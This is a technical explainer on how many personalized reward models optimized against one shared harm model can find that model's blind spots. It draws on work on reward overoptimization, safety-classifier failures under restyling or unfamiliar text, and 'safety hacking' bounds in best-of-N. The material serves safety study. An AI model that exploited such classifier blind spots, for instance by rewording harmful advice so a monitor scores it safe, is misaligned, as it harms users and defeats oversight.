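# Overoptimization of a shared harm model by many personalized rewards

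## How does one harm model constrain many personalized models?

Developers can adapt a large language model to individual people by recording which answers each person prefers, fitting a score that predicts those preferences, and steering the model toward high-scoring answers. They will often also want limits that hold for everybody. A harm model can enforce such limits. It is a second learned score, trained on judgments pooled from many people, that estimates how harmful an answer is. One harm model then constrains many personalized models. Like any learned score, the harm model has errors, and steering a model toward what its user likes can push it toward answers that the harm model misjudges, in a direction that differs between users. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains many personalized models against one harm model and counts the truly harmful answers as the number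 of users grows, so most claims about this setup are derivations from formulas or inferences from related experiments.

Suppose two users of the same assistant, Ana and Ben, both ask whether they can stop taking a prescribed blood-pressure drug now that they feel well. Ana likes short, definite answers and Ben likes long, sympathetic ones. The assistant has four possible answers, with the invented scores below. The harm model classes an answer as harmful if its harm score is above zero.

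| Answer | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines: keep taking it and ask your doctor | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| A long, kind explanation of why to keep taking it | 0 | 3 | −6 |
| "Yes, stop today" | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| A long, kind letter about trusting your body, which encourages letting the doses lapse | −1 | 4 | −1 |

The two middle columns are personal rewards, learned scores of how much a particular user would like an answer. If a developer discards every answer with a positive harm score and gives each user the best of the rest, Ana gets the two-line reply and Ben gets the letter. The letter is about as dangerous as the blunt "yes", but it lies in a blind spot, a region of harmful answers that the harm model scores as safe. Ben's reward happens to rank it first, while Ana's ranks it last.

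### Learning a reward and a harm score

Developers learn such scores from comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and the developer fits a reward $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, that predicts their choices. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

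An answer that scores two points above its rival should win about 88% of the time, and answers with equal scores should each win half the time. Training minimizes $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the choices people made. This loss depends only on score differences, so it doesn't set a zero point, and adding five to every answer's score leaves it unchanged.

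Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to earn a high reward, and charges it for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the common starting point:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model close to its reference, and it limits overoptimization of a reward model that may be inaccurate. In theory the problem has an exact solution, which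 *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on. The best $\pi$ multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

One reward has to carry both usefulness and safety here, and the two can pull apart, since a refusal may be safe and useless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Their crowdworkers marked each answer safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$ with the loss above. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $C$, their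 name for a harm model. In this second dataset $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and the label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w,x)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l,x))\big]$$

The comparison term orders answers by harm, and the label term sets the zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer on the border between safe and unsafe, give it a cost of 0, and treat each label as the result of a comparison with it. This pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Answers with $C \le 0$ form the accepted set. On test data, the cost model put 95.62% of answers on the right side of zero in the first of three training rounds and about 85% in the later two.

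Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have required $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every answer the model might give. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{J}_R(\theta) \;\text{ subject to }\; \mathcal{J}_C(\theta) \le 0, \qquad \mathcal{J}_R = \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)], \quad \mathcal{J}_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters and $d$ for a margin that the developer chooses. The Lagrangian form turns the limit into a price $\lambda$:

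$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-\mathcal{J}_R(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{J}_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the language model and adjusting the weight on the harm penalty. The weight rises if the average harm score exceeds the limit and falls if the score is below it. After Dai and colleagues' three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model.

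### Putting a personal reward in place of the common one

Personalization replaces $r$ with a separate $r_u$ for each user $u$ and leaves the cost $c$ alone:

$$\max_{\pi_u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the harm budget. Among the approaches to safe personalization that *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests is this one: personalized rewards together with a shared safety model that filters or constrains the output.

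*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives the closest formal treatment, though its experiments are mostly on simulated control tasks, with one preliminary language-style experiment. It writes each person's reward as a user-specific part plus a shared part, which is a penalty of $-K$ on unsafe actions and zero on everything else. If $K$ exceeds $2L$ times the largest user-specific reward, where $L$ is the number of steps in a course of action, then every user ranks every safe course above every unsafe one, however much their goals differ. An assumption of this kind, that users have different tastes but share the same line between safe and unsafe, justifies using a single harm model. However, Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers had an agreement rate of only 66.53% on safety, even though they worked from common guidelines. Lin and Brown's theorem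 also uses the true shared penalty, whereas a developer has only a learned estimate.

### Filter, penalty or limit on the average

A hard filter acts on individual answers when the model is used. The simplest setting for it is best-of-N, which draws $N$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes a version that first drops every draw that fails the safety model and gives no answer if none passes. Ben's letter came from this procedure. The filter only needs scores for the $N$ answers drawn. The same rule is far harder to impose in training because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero.

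A developer can instead subtract the harm score from the reward at a fixed weight and maximize $r_u - \lambda c$. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. The middle values, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the self-adjusting weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. A fixed weight also treats users unequally. In the table, at $\lambda = 0.3$, Ben's best answer becomes the kind explanation (4.8, against 4.3 for the letter). Ana's becomes "Yes, stop today" (3.4, against 2.9 for the two-line reply) and stays so until the weight passes 0.4.

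A developer who sets a limit on expected cost doesn't have to guess the weight. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reward, the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. A binary search can therefore find the weight at which the average cost on a small set of prompts meets the limit. They then use $r - \lambda c$ to rank best-of-N samples. Replacing $r$ with $r_u$ in their formula gives each user a separate weight $\lambda_u$, since different rewards favor answers of different cost. This per-user version is derived from their method, which they calibrate for one reward at a time.

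A limit on average harm lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit is $\mathbb{E}[c] \le 0$ and, for simplicity, there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ana's model can then answer "Yes, stop today" 60% of the time if it gives the two-line reply the other 40%, because $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$. This mixture earns a reward of 3.2, while the two-line reply alone earns 2, so optimization leads to the mixture. Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation. In their example, two answers with harm scores of −10 and +5 meet the limit on average, although the second is unsafe.

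They also showed this in training. They started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under the expected-cost limit did not make it safer. Training with $\max(c, 0)$ in place of $c$, so that an answer earns no credit for being safer than the threshold, reduced the number of unsafe answers. However, "unsafe" here means a positive score from the cost model, so the change does nothing about answers like Ben's letter. With many users, the result also depends on whose answers are averaged. If a developer sets one limit for the whole user base, Ben's mild answers can offset Ana's dangerous ones. A limit for each user allows offsetting only among that user's own answers.

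### How developers build personal rewards

One reward fitted to everyone's comparisons averages out differences in their tastes. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, and the pooled model scores both answers about the same. When one group supplies most of the data, the reward is instead skewed toward that group's preferences. Lin and Brown trained a reward on comparisons in which the majority contributed ten times as much as the others, and it overrated the behavior the majority wanted.

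The obvious alternative is a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, point out that one person's data may be too little for an accurate model. Other designs therefore share most of the machinery. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes a single model that receives the user's identifier along with the prompt, and another that learns an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the user, together with the reward. Low-rank methods go further and build every user's reward from a few common components. In *LoRe* (2025), written in the notation of *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the reward is

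$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top V^\top e(x,y)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is a numerical representation of the prompt and answer from a frozen model, $V$ holds $K$ reward directions common to all users, and $w_u$ records how much user $u$ cares about each. A new user needs only a few examples, enough to fit $w_u$. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar weighted sum of base rewards. Liu and colleagues share components inside the network instead: each user's adjustment to the reward model's parameters is a product $BW_u$, with $B$ common to everyone. On a dataset of summary comparisons their method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

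Sharing reduces the shortage of data but does not eliminate it. *One Adapts to Any* warns that reward hacking, where a model raises its score without giving the user what the user wanted, can be worse with personal rewards because they are based on limited and possibly narrow feedback.

### Goodhart's law as a curve

Goodhart's law, which predates language models, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used that score to generate 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. Then they optimized a language model against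 the smaller models, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. The gold reward rose with the learned reward at first, then peaked and fell while the learned reward kept rising. They use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing a learned score past the point where doing so still helps.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold reward:

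$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective. In the best-of-N formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of real gain, $\beta$ is the rate at which errors reduce it, and the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The KL divergence for best-of-N depends only on $N$. It is $\mathrm{KL} = \log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula on data up to 1,000 draws, and it held when they tested it at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the trade-off, though they caution that this may depend on training settings.

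Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance in these experiments. Few people are likely to supply that many alone, which is another reason to share components between users.

The models of 2022 were small, but later work has found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a judge of 70 billion parameters and best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws. It found that the highest attainable gold reward grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this law means that doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to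 roughly its fourth power. The law also ties the sensible KL budget to the logarithm of that number. The paper did not study personal rewards, but its law implies that a reward learned from a few dozen of one user's choices should be optimized very little.

These experiments track a single reward without a harm model. A penalty changes the objective to $r_u - \lambda c$, so underestimating $c$ raises it just as overestimating $r_u$ does. A filter uses $c$ only to reject answers. Optimization then maximizes the personal reward $r_u$ among the answers that pass, which in Ben's case include the letter.

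## What harmful outputs can a shared harm model miss?

Ben's letter passed the harm model because its score fell on the safe side of zero. To describe such cases in general, write $c(x,y)$ for the harm score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $h(x,y)$ for the truth: 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The accepted set then splits in two:

$$A(x) = \{y : c(x,y) \le 0\} = \underbrace{\{y \in A(x) : h(x,y)=0\}}_{\text{truly safe}} \;\cup\; \underbrace{\{y\in A(x) : h(x,y)=1\}}_{\text{missed harm}}$$

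A harm model has a blind spot when the harmful answers it misses cluster in one kind of answer, such as long letters that encourage a patient to skip doses. It can also reject safe answers. These false alarms make the assistant less useful, but they don't let harmful answers through.

Average accuracy can hide a blind spot, because a test set drawn from the reference model counts each kind of answer only as often as that model writes it. In this invented test, a harm model classifies 10,000 of the reference model's answers to health questions:

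| Kind of answer | Safe, accepted | Safe, rejected | Harmful, rejected | Harmful, accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 9,300 | 100 | 490 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Long and sympathetic | 60 | 0 | 2 | 38 | 62.0% |
| All | 9,360 | 100 | 492 | 48 | 98.5% |

Only 48 of the 9,408 accepted answers are harmful, about 0.5%, so a developer who looked at the bottom row would probably be satisfied. Suppose personalization then makes Ben's model write only long, sympathetic answers, with the same mix of safe and harmful ones as before. The harm model accepts 98% of them, and 39% of those it accepts are harmful. For Ana, whose model writes only short answers, the figure is about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that Ben's reward affects only the style. If it also favored the harmful letters over the safe ones, his harmful share would be higher.

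A stricter threshold sometimes helps. In the earlier table, rejecting every answer that scores above −2 removes Ben's letter (−1) and keeps both safe answers (−3 and −6), because the harmful letter scores higher than they do. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen safe one. At an AUC of 1, some threshold separates the two perfectly, and at 0.5 the ranking is no better than chance.

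The threshold also has to work on every kind of answer at once. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces a model that checks answers as they are being written. It uses one decision rule for all its benchmarks because the distribution a request comes from is unknown in deployment. Tuning a threshold to each benchmark would have inflated the model's macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by about three points. A developer who personalizes knows which user is asking and could set a stricter threshold for Ben than for Ana. But choosing it well takes labeled examples of Ben's answers, which the developer usually won't have.

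### Answers unlike the training data

Developers usually collect and label a harm model's training data before personalizing any models, so most of it comes from the reference model or similar models. If the reference model rarely writes letters like Ben's, the harm model must extrapolate from other kinds of answers to score one. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate harm models are on the outputs of personalized models. The closest studies test safety classifiers on other kinds of unfamiliar text.

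Several studies train a classifier on all but one of the available datasets, then test it on the missing one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. A simple classifier built on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, had an AUC of 0.997 on test examples from the same sources as its training data, and 0.912 on datasets it had not trained on. At 0.997, a classifier puts about 3 in every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order. At 0.912, it gets about 88 wrong. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found nearly the same drop with 29 datasets, from 0.998 to 0.918 for its best classifier. The drop can be much larger. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on familiar data and lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The safety classifier in *Writerslogic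 at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test set.

Most of these classifiers work on prompts, whereas a harm model scores answers. A new dataset is also probably a bigger change than a new user. The results show that accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on other data, but they don't show how much personalization would reduce accuracy.

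*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tried to elicit harmful answers from four language models using five methods, then compared human labels for 6,642 of the outputs with the verdicts of four published safety classifiers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the classifiers' accuracy was often close to chance and depended on which model had written the answers. On answers to plain harmful requests, one classifier was right 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B had written them and 58% when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem for another classifier, whose AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

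These numbers deserve less weight because the researchers labeled only answers that a separate automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, to save labeling effort. People found real harm in just 1,437 of them, so the test consists largely of that judge's false alarms, which makes it unusually hard. It also leaves out the answers the judge had passed, where one would look for blind spots. The dependence on the answering model is the more relevant finding, since each personalized model is slightly different.

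Unfamiliar text can also distort the harm model's confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives a 10% chance of being harmful, about 10% are. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between predicted and actual rates of harm on seven held-out benchmarks. The gap was 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for its successor Llama Guard 4, and between 11.9 and 19.8 for three sizes of ShieldGemma. The model that the paper proposes had the smallest gap, 8.75. The comparison has no matching figure for familiar text, so it doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the poor calibration. However, earlier work summarized in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that calibration worsened when the answers came from different models. If the scores are miscalibrated, a developer who sets the threshold to allow a 5% chance of harm may be allowing far more.

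### Scores that follow wording instead of meaning

A harm model can also learn the wrong thing from plentiful data. *Latent Undertow* attributes its classifiers' drop in accuracy to training data in which malicious intent correlates with surface features of particular datasets, so the classifiers learn a mixture of the two.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the cost model of Dai and colleagues on similar grounds and proposes an alternative. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Dai and colleagues' model scored this response as unsafe. It also scored a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the requested act "dangerous" and "unethical."

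In their larger tests, on 1,000 answers with known labels, the older cost model rejected 422 of the 466 safe answers and caught all 534 harmful ones. The model Pandit and colleagues trained for comparison on the same data rejected 22 safe answers and missed 8 harmful ones. The older model's overall accuracy of 58% is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported, though the test answers or the zero point may differ. The evidence on keywords is therefore evidence of false alarms. Pandit and colleagues also claim that harmful answers can pass if they avoid the alarming words, but these counts don't demonstrate that blind spot.

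In another test, they had both cost models score the same 1,000 answers from the model that Dai and colleagues had trained, and human experts checked the accepted ones. The older cost model accepted 94 answers, of which 8 were harmful. The rival accepted 786, of which 72 were harmful. Fixing the false alarms let through many more useful answers, but about 9% of the accepted answers were harmful with either model.

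Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the Bradley–Terry comparisons in the cost model's loss. Take two answers that are both labeled safe, with scores $C_1$ and $C_2$, where people consistently judge the second slightly more harmful. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the terms that involve $C_2$ are

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The comparisons push $C_2$ up and the labels push it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point:

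$$\sigma(C_2) = \frac{N}{K}\big(1-\sigma(C_2-C_1)\big)$$

If $C_1 = -0.9$, then $C_2$ reaches 0.1, which is on the unsafe side, once $N/K$ is about 2. Five answers are enough to reach that ratio, since $K$ answers form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

This example is weaker than it looks because it counts all ten pairs among the five answers as repeats of a single comparison and holds $C_1$ fixed. If training can lower both scores, say to −6 and −3, it satisfies both the comparisons and the labels better. The pressure therefore remains only for models that can't set every score freely. The same algebra also works in reverse. An answer labeled harmful but compared mostly with worse answers is pushed toward a score below zero, where the model would miss it. This is an inference from the formula, and there is no evidence of it in the error counts above.

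For direct evidence that wording alone can cause misses, the best source is Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each in three ordinary styles, one of which was a bulleted list. People who labeled the rewritten answers afresh agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety classifiers then scored both versions. The list format made all four slightly more accurate, but another of the styles raised the share of harmful answers that three of them missed:

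| Classifier | Missed, original answers | Missed, least favorable style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% |

WildGuard went from missing one of the 50 harmful answers to missing six, though nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the classifiers. With so few answers, the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. The experiment is still the closest measurement to personalization, because a personal reward would often learn a preference for a certain style.

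Some harm models are more consistent than others when the wording or surrounding text changes. *Style Over Substance* (2026) varied only the text around 600 replies. Most of the eight judges it tested gave nearly the same results, but Llama Guard 4 missed 12.3% of the harmful replies under one variation. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores shift when a sentence is paraphrased, and that smaller models are less consistent.

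### Harm that depends on the reader

Switching to a potassium-based salt substitute may help many people with high blood pressure, but it can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A harm model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input has to give this advice the same score for every user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) built the benchmark U-SafeBench around such responses, which it defines as safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users.

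In the exploratory study *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied the size of the effect. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and finance questions without personal details, and had another language model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The judge rated every answer for a generic user, then again with a specific user's profile. Healthcare and financial advice professionals wrote the profiles, which described users with low, medium or high vulnerability.

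Without a user profile, the answers averaged about 5 (safe). For highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged about 3 (somewhat unsafe) with all three models and in both fields. For low-vulnerability users, they scored 5 to 6. The judge was a language model whose ratings the researchers did not validate at scale against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size of about two points. Misses of this kind would mainly affect highly vulnerable users.

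People also disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all, as the low agreement among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers suggested. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated individual sensitivity to six kinds of toxic language from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model answers. For each person, they averaged the toxicity scores of the answers that person had rated, giving disliked answers more weight. The resulting profiles varied widely.

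However, the toxicity scores came from an automatic classifier, and Diaconescu and colleagues call the profiles a proxy. The formula also gives different profiles to two people who dislike every answer equally if one of them happened to see more toxic answers, so some of the variation may reflect what people saw. Diaconescu and colleagues argue more generally, based on earlier studies of how people label text, that pooling turns disagreement into a single target, usually at the expense of minority views.

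### Which misses more data can fix

More data can fix misses caused by unfamiliar answers if the new labels cover what the personalized models write. Letters like Ben's would be just as rare in another 100,000 labeled answers from the reference model.

When a harm model relies on wording, the new training examples have to separate wording from harm. Pandit and colleagues trained an alternative harm model on 2,500 examples, including safe answers with alarming words and harmful answers to disguised requests. Using it in Dai and colleagues' training method, with everything else unchanged, raised the share of answers that people judged safe from 64.0% to 75.3%. The prompts and the model's training data both came from Pandit and colleagues' own collection, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller. If their argument about Bradley–Terry is right, simply adding comparisons could do harm, since the number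 of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels.

Some misses can be corrected without retraining the harm model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added a small layer that estimates, from a classifier's internal representations, whether its verdict is likely to be wrong. In the best case among three classifiers and two datasets, the layer recovered 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. This means that the internal representations sometimes contain the information needed for a correct verdict even when the classifier's verdict is wrong.

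A shared harm model can miss harm that depends on the reader, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. Suppose an answer harms 5% of the people who might receive it. With unlimited labels from a representative group of users, a harm model trained on safe and unsafe labels converges to a probability of 5%, or a score of $\log(0.05/0.95) \approx -2.9$. This is well below zero, so the model accepts the answer for everyone, including the 5% it harms.

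The remedy is to also give the model a description of the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does this for real conversations from four countries in the Global South. It extracts health-related facts from what each user wrote, such as chronic conditions and family situation, and scores the response again with that profile. But people may not reveal enough. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to the prompts, chosen either by what users said they would disclose or by what professionals thought relevant, and neither choice fully closed the gap.

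Giving a harm model personal context might also make it miss harm that it would catch from the prompt and answer alone. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests assistants that remember their users, and argues that benign background can make a harmful request look legitimate. A harm model given the same background might make the same mistake.

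## How does optimizing one reward find those misses?

Optimizing a reward can find the harm model's misses in two ways. With a filter, the harm score only determines which answers are accepted, so optimization exploits its errors indirectly: the reward may happen to be higher for harmful answers among the accepted ones. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, an answer gains $\lambda$ points for each point by which the harm model underestimates its harm. This rewards the errors directly, even in answers that the user doesn't particularly like.

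Suppose the harm model had misjudged the letter more badly and scored it −8 instead of −1. With a filter, both scores pass, so Ben still gets the letter and Ana, whose reward ranks it last, still gets her two-line reply. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the letter scores $-1 + 8\lambda$ for Ana and the two-line reply scores $2 + 3\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ she gets the two-line reply (3.5 against 3). Above $\lambda = 0.6$ she gets the letter, and raising the weight further to make her answers safer only increases the letter's lead.

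### What a penalty pays for

Chittepu and colleagues derive that a penalty replaces $r$ with $r - \lambda c$ in the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If the harm model underestimates an answer's harm by $\delta$ points, that answer therefore becomes $\exp(\lambda\delta/\beta)$ times as likely, relative to other answers, as it would be with a correct score.

The weight that meets a given harm budget can become large. Chittepu and colleagues estimated it from 2,000 prompts with 20 reference answers each. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and best-of-20 selection, they report these values:

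| Budget for the average harm score | Weight $\lambda$ | Average harm score reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

No weight met a budget of −5. At a budget of −4.50, one point of error in the harm score counts as much as 17 points of reward, so the procedure comes close to picking the answer with the lowest predicted harm out of the 20. A developer who tightens the budget therefore relies more on the harm model being right.

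It is unclear whether this reduced true harm. On 1,024 test prompts, a separate harm model from the Beaver family rated the answers much more harmful at a weight of 0 than at the calibrated weight of 0.6. GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, and its harmlessness scores were nearly the same at weights of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini merging helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, so they would hardly show a trade-off between them.

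The ratings would also stay flat if a higher weight mostly lowered the predicted harm and left the true harm about the same. The Beaver model might not reveal this, because its developers also built the dataset that Chittepu and colleagues used to train their own harm model, so the two models could share errors. The same GPT-4o-mini judge did rate answers as less harmful at higher weights for three methods that apply the score token by token, so it can detect such changes. Human labels at each weight could distinguish between the explanations, but the comparison has none.

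Direct optimization also exploits the harm model's false alarms. Pandit and colleagues warn that a harm model can misguide the optimization if it penalizes certain words regardless of context. The language model then earns reward for avoiding those words, whether or not its answers become safer.

### Search inside the accepted set

Wachi and colleagues analyze the indirect pressure in best-of-$N$ with a hard filter, for one prompt and $N$ independent draws from the reference model. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer is truly harmful. If the harm model rejects every draw, the method returns nothing, which doesn't count as hacking.

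Take some reward level $t$ and draw one answer from the reference model. Wachi and colleagues work with the probability that this answer is safe, passes the harm model and scores above $t$, and with the same probability for a harmful answer:

$$T_{\text{safe}}(t) = P[y \in A,\; h(y)=0,\; r(y) > t], \qquad T_{\text{harm}}(t) = P[y \in A,\; h(y)=1,\; r(y) > t]$$

These are called joint tails. Each combines how often the reference model writes accepted answers of that kind with how often the reward rates them above $t$. Harmful answers can be rare in the accepted set and still have the larger tail at high $t$ if the reward favors them strongly enough.

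Hacking must occur if at least one harmful accepted answer scores above $t$ and no safe one does. It cannot occur if at least one safe accepted answer scores above some level $s$ and no harmful one does. The probabilities of these two events give a lower and an upper bound, which hold for any $t$ and $s$:

$$\big(1-T_{\text{safe}}(t)\big)^N - \big(1-T_{\text{safe}}(t)-T_{\text{harm}}(t)\big)^N \;\le\; P(\text{hacking})$$

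$$P(\text{hacking}) \;\le\; 1 - \big(1-T_{\text{harm}}(s)\big)^N + \big(1-T_{\text{harm}}(s)-T_{\text{safe}}(s)\big)^N$$

In the lower bound, the first term is the probability that no safe accepted answer among the $N$ draws exceeds $t$. The second is the probability that no accepted answer, safe or harmful, exceeds $t$. Their difference is the probability that at least one harmful accepted answer exceeds $t$ and no safe one does.

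Let $t$ be the highest reward of any safe accepted answer, and suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers are harmful, are accepted and have a reward above $t$. Then $T_{\text{safe}} = 0$, $T_{\text{harm}} = 0.01$, and the lower bound is $1 - 0.99^N$. This is 0.01 for a single draw, about 0.63 for 100 draws and 0.99 for 500. The three cases use the same harm model and reference model and differ only in the amount of search.

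Usually a few safe answers will also score very high. If $T_{\text{safe}}(t) = 0.001$ and $T_{\text{harm}}(t)$ is still 0.01, the lower bound is 0.57 at $N = 100$ and 0.60 at $N = 500$, but it falls to 0.37 at $N = 1{,}000$, because by then a safe answer above $t$ has probably turned up as well. What happens at larger $N$ depends on which kind of answer is more common at still higher levels. Wachi and colleagues prove that hacking becomes certain as $N$ grows if there is a sequence of levels $t_N$ with

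$$N\,T_{\text{safe}}(t_N) \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,T_{\text{harm}}(t_N) \to \infty$$

The expected number of draws above the level $t_N$ is $N\,T(t_N)$. The condition therefore holds when the level can rise with $N$ so that safe answers above it disappear while harmful ones keep increasing in number.

A version of this also holds for finite $N$. If the expected number of safe answers above some reward level is at most 0.1 and the expected number of harmful ones is at least 3, the probability of hacking is at least $0.9 \times (1 - e^{-3})$, or about 0.86. If the safe and harmful counts are swapped, it is at most $0.1 + e^{-3}$, or about 0.15. So more search can also protect users when the highest-reward answers are safe.

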